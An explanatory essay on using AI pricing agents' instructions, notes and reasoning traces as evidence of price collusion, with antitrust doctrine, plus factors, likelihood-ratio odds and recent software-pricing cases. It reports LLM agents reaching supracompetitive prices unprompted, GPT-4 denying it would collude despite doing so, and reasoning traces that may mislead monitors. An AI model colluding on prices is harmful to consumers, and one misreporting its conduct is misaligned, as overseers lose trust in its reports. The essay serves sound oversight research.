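# Reading AI agents' instructions and reasoning as evidence of collusion

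## What counts as collusion, and what text an AI agent leaves behind

Collusion is coordination between rival firms that keeps prices higher than competition would. Investigators have usually looked for it in prices and in what people wrote or said to one another. Some firms now use AI agents, programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), to read market data and set prices without a person approving each one. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing. Unlike older pricing software, which worked in numbers, these agents are given instructions in plain language and write out plans and reasons before they name a price.

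Suppose two competing sellers each use an AI agent to set prices, and both agents charge the same high price for months. The firms exchanged no messages. An investigator obtains the agents' instructions, the notes they kept and the reasoning they wrote before setting each price. Lawyers and economists define collusion differently, so whether this material could show it depends on which definition is used.

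### Explicit and tacit collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts take all three words to mean an agreement. Cross (2021), in *Antitrust Law*, a guide for US federal judges, explains that an explicit agreement can be express or inferred. A plaintiff proves an express agreement with direct evidence of the words the firms exchanged, and an inferred one with circumstantial evidence of how they dealt with each other. Explicit collusion is coordination of this sort, through communication or a deal. The offence is complete once the firms agree, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone carried out the agreement.

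Rivals collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without an agreement in words. Cross illustrates this with four petrol stations at one crossroads, two hundred miles from any other. They sell only fuel, all of it the same, and each displays its price on a large sign. If one owner raises the price and the other three don't, the first station loses its customers, but its owner can immediately lower the price again. If the other three each decide separately to match the increase, all four charge more without having spoken to one another.

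Most competition law does not prohibit tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by anticipating each other's reactions rather than by agreeing to do so. In the United States, the Supreme Court has called the practice "not in itself unlawful", and in 2007 it held that parallel conduct alone is not enough to support a claim. *Tacit Agreement Under Sherman Act Section 1* (2017) states that mere interdependence is legal however far it raises prices. A federal appeals court gave the usual reason in 1988. Judges consider such pricing undesirable but cannot write a workable order against it, because no court can sensibly tell a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

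*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, offers another reason. It argues that the law could tolerate tacit collusion because people find it so hard to sustain, and that AI agents remove this difficulty. The paper also gives the obvious reply, that a ban would hold software to a stricter standard than a human manager who watches the same signals and responds in the same way. The appeals court's worry about remedies does not depend on tacit collusion being difficult, so it would still apply even if the paper is right about how easily agents tacitly collude.

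Tacit collusion is not inevitable in a market with few sellers. In Cross's variation on the crossroads example, one station has a shop and wants cheap petrol to draw customers in, another employs only family members and has low labour costs, and a third gives discounts to a local fleet. Each owner now prefers a different price, so identical prices at all four stations are hard to explain unless the owners talked. Courts therefore look beyond parallel prices for plus factors, which are further facts that make agreement more likely than independent action.

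### The pricing game

Most experiments on AI agents and collusion use one simple market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the version that others copy. Their sellers used Q-learning, an older kind of algorithm that learns by trial and error. Fish and colleagues used language models as the sellers instead.

Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices simultaneously in each of 300 rounds. After each round, each seller sees both prices and its own sales and profit. They can communicate only through their prices. In Fish and colleagues' version, the agents know their unit cost but not how demand works, and nobody tells them that the competitor is also a machine.

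Demand follows what economists call a logit formula. With the standard settings, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. In words, each product has an attractiveness that depends on its quality (2 for both) minus its price, and a seller's share of the 100 potential units is the attractiveness of its own product divided by the total. The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. The 0.25, usually written μ, measures how different the products are; a smaller value would send more buyers to the cheaper seller. Each unit costs 1 to make, so profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

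A seller who takes the rival's price as fixed earns the most with a markup over cost of μ/(1 − s), where s is that seller's share of the potential units. When both sellers do this, each has a share of about 0.47 and charges about 1.47. This is the competitive price, and it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist who owned both products would instead choose a markup of μ/(1 − 2s), for a price of about 1.92, because it loses nothing when a buyer switches from one product to the other. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive. In the three-seller version that Lee and Park (2026) also ran in *Faithful yet Collusive*, the competitive price is about 1.37 and the monopoly price about 2.00.

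Researchers usually score a run by profit and not by price. The profit gain, written Δ, is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 when the sellers together earn what a monopolist would. In the position paper's experiments, the competitive profit is 22.30 per firm per round and the monopoly profit is 33.75. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model, instructed simply to maximise profit, charged an average price of 1.67 and earned an average of 27.36 per firm per round. Their Δ was therefore (27.36 − 22.30) ÷ (33.75 − 22.30), or about 0.44.

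A negative Δ means that profits fell below the competitive level. Lee and Park interpret this as destructive competition, but it can also happen when a seller charges far too much. When the position paper's team recast the task as a symbolic mathematics problem, the same DeepSeek model charged 2.83 on average and scored −1.31. That price was higher than a monopolist would have charged, yet the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. Readers therefore need to see the prices to interpret Δ.

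### How high prices hold without a deal

At the monopoly price, each seller has a reason to cheat, because it can earn more in a single round by undercutting the other. The demand formula implies that each earns 33.75 a round if both charge 1.925. If one cuts its price by a tenth, to about 1.73, it earns 40.56 and the other earns 23.71.

Over many rounds, cutting the price pays only if the rival does nothing. If the rival matches the cut and both stay at 1.73, each earns 31.26, about 2.5 less per round than before, and three such rounds wipe out the cheat's one-off gain of 6.8. If the rival responds more harshly and both fall to the competitive price, one round is enough to wipe it out. A seller who expects such a response keeps its price high. Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme, in which sellers respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices and to a return to high prices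 by raising them again.

Calvano and colleagues showed that simple algorithms can learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. After the algorithms had settled on high prices, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its own price by about 13 percent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. A short price war followed, and in most cases prices recovered after five to seven rounds. The punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory, so that they could not punish price cuts, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

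Many economists count high prices as collusion only if sellers punish a rival for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone are not proof, since sellers may simply have failed to find the better price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices against different scripted rivals, then had each trained model play against its own copy. One model had trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting. Both ended up charging about twice their cost, with nearly identical profits. In the first pair, neither copy reacted when the other was forced to cut its price by 10 percent, and the cut was profitable. In the second pair, the other copy matched the cut in full and the cut lost money, although this held in only four of nine training runs. Δ is nearly the same for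 both pairs, so it cannot distinguish them.

Conduct can therefore meet the legal test for collusion but not the economic one, or the reverse. A cartel agreement that no member would enforce is illegal, but an economist would hardly consider it effective collusion. Two sellers who keep prices high because each would respond to the other's price cut are colluding in the economist's sense, but they are acting lawfully if they never agreed to do so. An agent's text might provide evidence for either test. It could record an understanding with a rival, or it could describe how the agent intends to respond to a price cut that never happened, which the price history cannot show.

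### The kinds of text

An agent produces or receives several sorts of writing, and they differ in author and audience.

| Text | Who writes it | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (the prompt) | The firm's staff, a supplier of pricing tools, or another model | The agent |
| Notes | The agent | The same agent at its next decision |
| Reasoning trace (chain of thought) | The model, before it acts | No particular reader; it is working text |
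| Rationale | The agent | The person who uses it |
| Messages | The agent | Other agents, including a rival's |

Fish and colleagues gave the agents in their experiments short, ordinary instructions. They told the model to help a user set a price, with long-run profit as the top priority, and supplied the unit cost, a ceiling on what customers would pay and the last 100 rounds of market data. The instructions did not mention cooperation or price wars, but the agents still reached prices above the competitive level.

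AI agents need notes because a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Fish and colleagues gave each agent two files, one for plans and one for insights, which the agent rewrote every round and received back in the next. In a test with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them between rounds. The plans from the 42 main two-seller runs come to 88,419 sentences, a kind of record that human pricing managers rarely leave.

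How a reasoning trace is produced affects how much of it an investigator can get. Some agents write out their reasoning because the prompt includes an instruction to do so. Fish and colleagues had their agents fill in a field for observations and thoughts before writing new notes and a price, and Lee and Park told theirs to reason step by step. This text is part of the model's ordinary output, so whoever keeps the logs has all of it. Newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-R1, also produce a trace without being prompted to, because they were trained to work through a problem before answering. Anyone who runs an open model like DeepSeek-R1 can read that trace in full, but the provider of a closed model may hide it and release only a summary or nothing. If the prompt for a closed model also includes a request for reasons, the investigator may have the resulting explanation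 but not the longer working text, which stays with the provider.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what an overseer may see by its distance from the computation. The model's internal activations are closest, followed by the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step away can lose or distort information. A summary may drop hedges and changes of mind, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Their warning is plausible, but their experiments covered only activations and raw traces.

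The rationale for the user is the least direct evidence of an agent's conduct, and it can be worth very little. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through the ordinary ChatGPT interface, whether it would lead a seller to collude with others. Its answer was no, although the same family of model had priced well above the competitive level in their experiments.

Messages matter most to a lawyer because a message from one firm's agent to another's about raising prices together would be direct evidence of an agreement. By design, agents in the standard pricing game cannot send each other messages, so the game tests only for tacit collusion.

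A trace is faithful if it reports what drove the agent's decision. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the trace what the agent is doing, whether or not every step is faithful.

Suppose an agent writes that a lower price would start a price war, then chooses 1.80. The trace is faithful only if that concern affected its choice of price. If the agent was instead repeating a round number from its price history, the stated reason is false, but a reader may still learn from the trace that the agent means to stay at 1.80 whatever its rival does. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) makes the general point that monitoring can work on an unfaithful trace. It also describes the reverse case, in which a model that talks itself into a bad conclusion may report its reasoning faithfully and still persuade the monitor that nothing is wrong.

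Li and colleagues add that monitorability depends on the particular reader, who has to do better than a simple baseline on new cases. In one of their tests, a monitor correctly identified the answers a model had changed after a hint from an authority. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test did not show that the trace helped. For pricing agents, the equivalent baseline is the price record, which an investigator can usually read without a trace.

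## How courts and economists infer an agreement from plus factors

A US price-fixing case starts with the price record, but that record is never enough on its own to prove an agreement. Price fixers face up to ten years in prison, so they take care to leave little direct evidence. Leslie (2025), in *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox*, cites studies estimating that authorities investigate or prosecute only about one conspiracy in ten.

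Most private plaintiffs build a circumstantial case in two steps. They first show that the defendants acted in parallel, usually by raising prices at about the same time and by similar amounts. They then present plus factors to show that the firms had an agreement and did not merely collude tacitly. The judge therefore usually has to decide whether the firms formed a secret cartel or only watched one another closely, and the alternative to a cartel is rarely a fiercely competitive market.

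### The standard of proof

The Supreme Court developed this test over about seventy years. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), it held that film distributors had conspired, even without an earlier agreement among themselves, because each knew of an invitation to join a common plan and went along with it. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), the Court acknowledged that judges had become readier to infer conspiracy from parallel behaviour, but held that a plaintiff at trial needs more evidence than such behaviour alone.

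Under *Monsanto* (1984), a case about minimum resale prices, a plaintiff can win a jury verdict only with evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action and that points to a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues object in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (2011) that this formula doesn't separate lawful from unlawful conduct. Sellers who have never spoken could be described as committed to a common scheme if they repeatedly match each other's price increases, each knowing that higher prices will hold only if all of them follow.

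In *Matsushita* (1986), the Court applied the Monsanto test at summary judgment, when a judge who has seen the evidence decides whether there is anything for a jury to resolve. Conduct that is as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy is not enough on its own to get a plaintiff to trial. The plaintiffs alleged an unusual conspiracy in which Japanese electronics makers sold below cost in the United States for years in order to charge monopoly prices later. The Court worried that a mistaken finding would discourage firms from cutting prices. Kovacic and colleagues point out that this worry has much less force when firms are accused of raising prices.

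In 2007, *Twombly* applied a similar screen earlier, to the complaint itself. A plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct plus a bare assertion of conspiracy is not enough. The Court wanted to spare defendants in weak cases the cost of handing over their files and the resulting pressure to settle. A plaintiff therefore usually needs plus factors that are visible from outside the firm before seeing any internal document.

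In a case about text-message prices, the four defendants had 90 percent of the market and raised prices while their costs were falling steeply. In 2010 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, reasoning that falling costs would normally tempt each seller to cut its price a little and take customers from the others. In 2015, once the evidence had been gathered, the same court ended the case before trial because the plaintiffs didn't have enough to prove an agreement.

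### Eight things a cartel does

Judges have recognised dozens of plus factors but have seldom ranked them. Kovacic, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and three economists proposed sorting them by what a cartel must do to work. They compared their eight classes with a well-known list of fourteen plus factors by Richard Posner, a judge and antitrust scholar. Nine of Posner's factors concerned price, and none concerned how firms pay their sales staff or how cartel members compensate one another.

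High prices are weak evidence of collusion unless an economist can estimate what prices would have been without a cartel. Kovacic and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model to data from a period or region where nobody suspects collusion, using only costs, demand and other factors a cartel could not manipulate. If actual prices fall outside the predicted range at a high level of confidence, the evidence becomes strong. The timing of price announcements can also be evidence. In the vitamins cartel of the 1990s, about half of the announcements came well before the new price took effect, compared with 5 percent in an earlier period when explicit collusion was unlikely. The delay gave members time to see whether customers would accept an increase, and to withdraw it if they didn't.

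**Restricting output.** Firms cut production in a recession even without an agreement. Limiting production when demand is strong and prices are high is much harder to explain without one, because each firm gives up profitable sales. In one lawsuit, a wholesaler accused American potato growers of agreeing to limit planting and of paying farmers to destroy potatoes.

**Changing incentives inside each firm.** Executives who join a cartel cannot openly tell their staff about it, and salespeople who earn bonuses for winning customers will keep undercutting the other members unless those incentives change. In 1989 the divisional chairmen of three vitamin makers, Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc, met in Zurich and agreed on a policy of "price before volume". Where products are nearly identical, a firm that adopted this policy alone would quickly lose business.

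**Dividing the gains.** Cartel members may divide the market by percentage, customer or territory. Stable market shares are a common sign of this, but how strongly they suggest collusion depends on the industry. Makers of linerboard, the brown outer layer of cardboard boxes, run their machines day and night at a single speed, so their shares of production hardly change even without an agreement. Stable shares are stronger evidence when prices are rising and firms have spare capacity they could use to win customers.

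When some vitamin makers sold less than the cartel had allotted them, other members compensated them by buying their product. Roche bought from Rhône-Poulenc in 1996, and both Roche and BASF did so in 1997. Without an agreement, a firm with idle machinery has little reason to pay a rival's full price for something it could make itself.

**Communicating and monitoring.** Suppose a seller knows which customers bought from its rival last quarter, how much they bought and what they paid. The seller would want this information, but the rival would have no reason of its own to provide it. Kovacic and colleagues treat a seller's knowledge of a rival's production figures, or of a deal between two others, in the same way.

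**Enforcing the agreement.** Cartels in the early twentieth century made members deposit money that they would forfeit if they cheated. Modern cartels seldom leave such obvious evidence. Spare capacity can serve as a threat and a price war as a punishment, but both also occur without an agreement. Enforcement is the only class of plus factors that includes none of the authors' strongest. Many economists treat the response to a price cut as the mark of collusion, but it is therefore poor evidence of an agreement.

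**Acting as one dominant firm.** Suppose three firms each have about a third of the market, and a fourth firm, with about 1 percent, needs an ingredient that only the other three control. Any one of the three could profit by selling the ingredient to the fourth firm. If all three refuse, they are behaving as a monopolist might, although none of them is large enough to be one.

The strength of plus factors as evidence of an agreement depends partly on how buyers behave. Kovacic and colleagues imagine two sellers with costs of $10 a unit who both charge the monopoly price of $25. If buyers accept posted prices, as motorists do at a petrol station, the sellers might reach that price by watching each other. Industrial buyers invite bids, play suppliers off against one another and threaten to import. With buyers like these, a price of $25 is unlikely to last unless the sellers do more than watch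 each other. Only two firms made one form of vitamin A in the 1990s, and they still needed an explicit agreement to reach monopoly prices. The standard pricing game, by contrast, represents buyers with a demand formula, so they don't bargain.

### From factors to odds

Kovacic and colleagues rank plus factors by a ratio that they call strength and statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

strength = (probability of seeing the factor if there is a cartel) ÷ (probability of seeing it if there is not)

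A fact with a ratio above 1 is a plus factor. At exactly 1 it is uninformative, and below 1 it counts in the defendants' favour. The ratio enters the calculation through Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. With C for a cartel and F for the factor, the theorem reads

P(C given F) = P(F given C) × P(C) ÷ [ P(F given C) × P(C) + P(F given no C) × P(no C) ]

It is easier to use in terms of odds:

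odds of a cartel after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The paper illustrates this with invented but reasonable numbers, starting from a 25 percent chance of a cartel. Suppose 15 percent of cartels switch their sales staff to "price before volume", but only one in a thousand innocent groups of firms does. The ratio is 150, and the probability of a cartel rises to 98 percent. Suppose instead that the evidence is stable market shares, which are found in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of innocent markets. The ratio is then about 3.3, and the probability rises from 25 percent to only 53 percent.

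In this example, stable shares are far more common among cartels than changed sales incentives are, but they are much weaker evidence of a cartel. A super plus factor is conduct that can occur under an agreement and is highly unlikely without one. It need not be typical of cartels, so its absence is only weak evidence against one. With the same numbers, finding that the firms had not changed their sales incentives would lower the probability of a cartel only from 25 to about 22 percent.

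The paper also grades plus factors by how many are needed to reach a given level of proof. It assumes even odds of collusion at the outset and takes a 90 percent probability as a rough standard for a criminal conviction. The factors' combined likelihood ratio must then exceed 9. One factor with a ratio of 10 is enough, as are two independent factors with ratios of 4, three of 3 or four of 2. In a civil case, which requires a probability of just over 50 percent, almost any plus factor would be enough.

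That last result depends heavily on the even starting odds. With odds of 1:9, a factor of 10 would bring the probability to only 53 percent. Kovacic and colleagues start the calculation after someone has observed parallel conduct, and they let market structure influence the prior odds. An analyst who has already raised the prior because a market has few sellers should not count that again as a plus factor.

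If convicting an innocent firm does harm h₁ and acquitting a guilty one does harm h₂, a court minimises expected harm by convicting only when the probability of collusion exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + h₂/h₁). A threshold of 90 percent implies that convicting an innocent firm is nine times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one.

Overlapping evidence causes the most trouble in practice. The following numbers are purely illustrative. An investigator starts with odds of 1:9, a 10 percent chance of a cartel, and learns that no customer has changed supplier for years, a fact with a ratio of 3. The investigator then learns that the firms stopped rewarding their sales staff for volume, with a ratio of 4. If the two facts are independent of each other, both where there is a cartel and where there isn't, their ratios multiply:

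1/9 × 3 × 4 = 12/9, or about 57 percent

Now replace the second fact with stable market shares, and suppose that they too have a ratio of 4 when considered alone. If customers buy steady amounts and never change supplier, market shares cannot move. The second fact follows from the first and has a ratio of 1 once the first is known:

1/9 × 3 × 1 = 3/9, or 25 percent

In general, the ratio for a second factor must be calculated given the first. Kovacic and colleagues note that a combination of factors can be stronger or weaker than any single factor in it.

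Nobody can look these ratios up, because records of convicted cartels show what those cartels did but not how often innocent firms do the same, and undetected cartels may have behaved differently. The authors also think it makes little sense to average across industries as different as linerboard and vitamins. Economic theory can supply the answer for some super plus factors, because it implies that a firm acting alone would almost never show them. For the rest, someone has to estimate the ratio for the market in question. The method is still useful without precise figures, because anyone who offers a plus factor has to consider how often innocent firms would show it too.

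### Judging factors one at a time

The Supreme Court said in *Continental Ore* (1962) that courts should not assess each piece of a plaintiff's evidence separately and then disregard it when assessing the next. Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, argues that federal judges regularly quote this rule and then ignore it, giving a factor no weight once they find that it does not prove a conspiracy "alone" or "without more". Leslie attributes part of the error to judges applying the *Matsushita* test to each factor instead of to the evidence as a whole.

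The main example is a case against US chocolate makers. The plaintiffs showed that the market was concentrated and that executives had the opportunity to conspire. They also had evidence that the companies held one another's confidential pricing documents, raised prices by more than their costs explained, gave false reasons for the increases, and fixed prices in another country during the same period. The appeals court considered these points one by one and upheld summary judgment for the companies in 2015.

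The odds formula supports Leslie's criticism. In the example above, the first factor alone gives a 25 percent probability of conspiracy, and the second alone gives 31 percent. A judge who asked whether each factor proved a conspiracy by itself would reject both, even though together they make a conspiracy more likely than not.

Leslie goes further and argues that plus factors strengthen each other, so that three may be worth as much as four or five. They sometimes do, as when rivals exchange sales figures and one buys goods from another. Each practice might have an innocent explanation, but if the purchases match the shortfalls in the figures, it is much harder to believe that both were innocent. In other cases the factors overlap. Leslie counts price fixing abroad as a plus factor and adds that it also proves motive, opportunity and communication between the firms. A judge who then counted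 motive and opportunity separately would be using the same fact more than once.

### Whether plus factors only describe an oligopoly

Leslie has more recently criticized how judges reason about markets with few sellers. In Leslie's account, judges think such firms can keep prices high by watching each other and so have no need to conspire, and they conclude that evidence of a conspiracy deserves less weight. But a cartel is also easier to negotiate, police and hide when there are few sellers, so this reasoning makes price fixing hardest to prove where it is most likely.

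In a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment, the plaintiff had evidence that rivals exchanged confidential information, sold to one another below the market price and abruptly changed how they did business. The trial court required evidence of conduct so unusual that no reasonable firm would have done it without an advance agreement. The appeals court upheld summary judgment for the defendant in 2017 and said the plaintiff's expert evidence was of a kind that has "diminished value" in an oligopoly.

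Leslie answers that firms in concentrated markets still have good reasons to talk. Sellers with different costs prefer different prices, and they can't negotiate a compromise just by watching each other. Unless its rivals have promised to follow, the first seller to raise its price loses sales until they do. A buyer may falsely claim to have a cheaper offer from a rival and set off a price war that a phone call between the sellers would have prevented. Sellers may also want to agree on how to detect and punish cheating.

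Many judges, however, are sceptical of plus factors. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard, observing that many supposed plus factors show only that a market is chronically uncompetitive and do not help to tell an agreement from parallel behaviour. Page, in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*, takes the same view of most of the factors that courts list. Every seller in an oligopoly has a motive to want higher prices. Raising a price while costs fall looks irrational in a competitive market, but it makes sense for a firm that expects its rivals to follow. Some courts therefore give most weight to evidence of a traditional conspiracy, meaning that the defendants got together and exchanged assurances.

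In terms of odds, the disagreement is about the size of a few likelihood ratios. Having few sellers makes both cartels and tacit collusion easier, so its ratio could be close to 1 even if most cartels form in markets with few sellers. Leslie cites studies of past cartels showing that firms in concentrated markets do conspire, which refutes the idea that they never need to. But those studies don't show what share of parallel price increases in concentrated markets comes from cartels, because they don't count the innocent increases. Judges who assume that tacit collusion is the usual explanation don't have that count either.

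Leslie has the stronger argument about conduct. Tacit collusion can explain a matched price increase, but it doesn't explain why a firm would hand its confidential price plans to a rival. Such evidence should keep most of its weight no matter how few sellers there are.

### Whether tacit collusion should be unlawful

These cases reflect an older debate about whether courts should have to distinguish tacit collusion from agreement. In 1962 the antitrust scholar Donald Turner argued that sellers who merely take their rivals' likely reactions into account should not count as conspirators, even if they avoid competing on price. He also doubted that a court could find a remedy. Posner replied in the late 1960s that tacit collusion should, in some circumstances, count as an agreement under Section 1. In a 2002 case about corn syrup, Posner, by then a judge, still read the statute as broad enough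 to cover an agreement made without any communication.

Turner and Posner both regarded tacit collusion as harmful, but they differed over what a court could do about it. In 2014, reviewing a book by the law professor Louis Kaplow, Posner conceded that he had underestimated Turner's doubts about a remedy. Replacing court orders with fines would not solve the problem, since a manager who wanted to obey the law would still have to know which prices were allowed. Kaplow still favours addressing economic questions directly, such as how to detect coordinated pricing and which remedies would do more good than harm, rather than arguing over the word "agreement", but the courts have not adopted this approach.

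Page defends a category between an express agreement and merely watching rivals. *Twombly* refers to an agreement that may be "tacit or express", though one federal judge dismissed the word "tacit" as a mistake. In Page's account, rivals reach a tacit agreement when they deliberately communicate in ways that do not benefit consumers and that a court can identify and deter. A firm that simply matches a posted price has not agreed to anything under this test. Firms might have reached a tacit agreement if they announce future price increases that customers cannot yet act on, then revise them until they all match. A court could forbid these announcements without telling anyone what to charge, so Turner's objection would be much weaker.

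Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, rivals knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without concluding an agreement. The term does not cover tacit collusion. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking platform had sent agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. Proof that the operator had sent the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

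### What cartel members wrote

Internal documents often provide the evidence that prices cannot. In a flat glass case, an executive wrote a letter about meeting a competitor at a trade fair and reported that the competitor fully supported the proposed price increase. One of the corn syrup makers referred to an "understanding within the industry" not to undercut each other's prices. Leslie classes such material as circumstantial evidence when a reader has to interpret it, though it may come close to an admission.

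The same email can be consistent with an agreement or with lawful conduct. An email in the titanium dioxide case praised the producers for being disciplined, respecting each other's market positions and holding their prices. One judge thought that a jury should hear the case, but the majority disagreed. The plaintiffs in the text-message case lost even though they had an email in which one defendant's employee called the industry's price increases collusive. "Collusive" could refer to a secret deal or to firms following each other's prices, which is lawful. Documents like these are stronger evidence of an agreement when they record a contact or a promise, because tacit collusion requires neither.

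An invitation to collude is valuable evidence even without proof that anyone accepted. In the best-known example, the president of American Airlines phoned the president of Braniff Airlines, told him to raise fares by 20 percent and promised to do the same the next morning. Braniff's president recorded the call and gave the recording to the government. Braniff had refused, so there was no agreement to prosecute under Section 1, and the government sued American for attempted monopolisation.

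Most conspirators are more careful. Leslie lists aliases and code names, remote meeting places, encrypted email, sham trade associations, shredded records, and documents forged to suggest innocence. These methods can themselves become evidence. In a case about urethane chemicals, executives had called competitors from pay phones, used a prepaid phone card, and met them in coffee shops and hotels. Managers with nothing to hide seldom go to such trouble, so the likelihood ratio is high.

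False explanations are weaker evidence, because a law-abiding firm might well blame its costs rather than admit that it expected customers to pay more. Leslie, however, argues that law-abiding firms have no reason to lie about why they raised prices. The court in the Martha's Vineyard case took a middle position, that a pretext can strengthen an inference of joint action but cannot create one.

Cartel members also know the law on tacit collusion and prepare their cover stories to fit it. Kovacic and colleagues cite two examples from European Commission decisions. In the vitamins cartel, one producer would announce a price increase and the others would follow, so that they could pass off a planned rise as ordinary price leadership. The makers of cartonboard, used for packaging, also tried to make their regular, industry-wide increases look like the normal behaviour of an oligopoly. An investigator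 would therefore expect to find records in which a firm explains each increase as a response to a competitor's announcement both at an innocent firm and at a guilty one that had planned ahead.

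## How plus factors apply when software sets the price

Most lawsuits over pricing software concern rivals that buy the same product from one supplier. Lawyers call the alleged arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub, the firms are the spokes, and an agreement among the firms is the rim. If the rim exists, the firms have engaged in price fixing, which is illegal whatever its effect on the market. Without it, they have only separate contracts with the supplier, and a plaintiff must show that those contracts harmed competition. Firms seldom put such an agreement in writing, so courts use plus factors to look for one.

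### What US law covers so far

Two appeals courts have considered hotel-pricing software from the same company, Cendyn, and reached opposite results. In the first case, from Las Vegas, Judge Bea's opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) described software that recommended room prices at least daily and could load them automatically, though the hotels did not have to accept them. Cendyn advertised that its customers accepted 90 percent of its recommendations. The hotels adopted the software over about ten years, beginning with Caesars in 2004. The plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The court therefore decided only whether the separate licences restrained competition, and held that they did not. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear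 the case (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

According to *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026), hotel guests in Atlantic City alleged that six casino-hotels continuously sent Cendyn their private prices and occupancy figures, and that the software used all of this data to recommend rates to each hotel. Staff could override a rate only in exceptional circumstances, and each hotel received a score for how often it did so. In July 2026 the appeals court reinstated the case. It accepted two familiar plus factors: the hotels had a motive, because they had been in financial trouble, and they acted against self-interest by not undercutting one another. It did not require the plaintiffs to explain how the algorithm worked. *Atlantic City hotel operators must face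 US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (MLex, 2026) adds that the judges faulted the lower court for taking too little account of how complex and new such software is.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because only the second court had to decide whether the hotels had agreed with one another. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus forming that a claim of agreement can survive if the software based its recommendations on a pool of rivals' confidential information, but otherwise fails. Plaintiffs must later prove the pooling. In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California case about rent-setting software, the defendants won before trial because the product did not mix non-public data, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*.

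The US Justice Department also focused on pooling in its case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, and several large landlords. Steptoe, another law firm, summarises the government's theory as being that each landlord that shares its data understands that competitors are sharing theirs and that all of them benefit. The department maintains this while conceding that landlords reject the recommended price for a new lease more often than not. RealPage settled in November 2025. Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement, listed the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

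Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, agreed to settle in July 2026, subject to court approval. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the company's own pricing software may not use other landlords' non-public data for training or for setting rents. In addition to its claims about software, the Justice Department alleged that the landlords talked to one another about rents and about the settings of RealPage's product.

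Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, distinguishes between sellers who exchange information and sellers who commit to a price. Sellers who send data to a supplier and get it back in aggregated form have exchanged information, which is often lawful but can serve as a plus factor. If each also promises the supplier that it will charge the recommended price, they have joined a price-fixing conspiracy, even if they never speak to one another. Hovenkamp thinks the Las Vegas case was wrongly decided because the hotels usually followed the recommendations.

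California changed its antitrust law in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The data can be public, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). The statute prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and separately prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes complaints under the state's antitrust act easier to write, whether or not they involve software, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. They must still allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. This rule applies only to complaints, so plus factors matter as much as before when a court considers the evidence.

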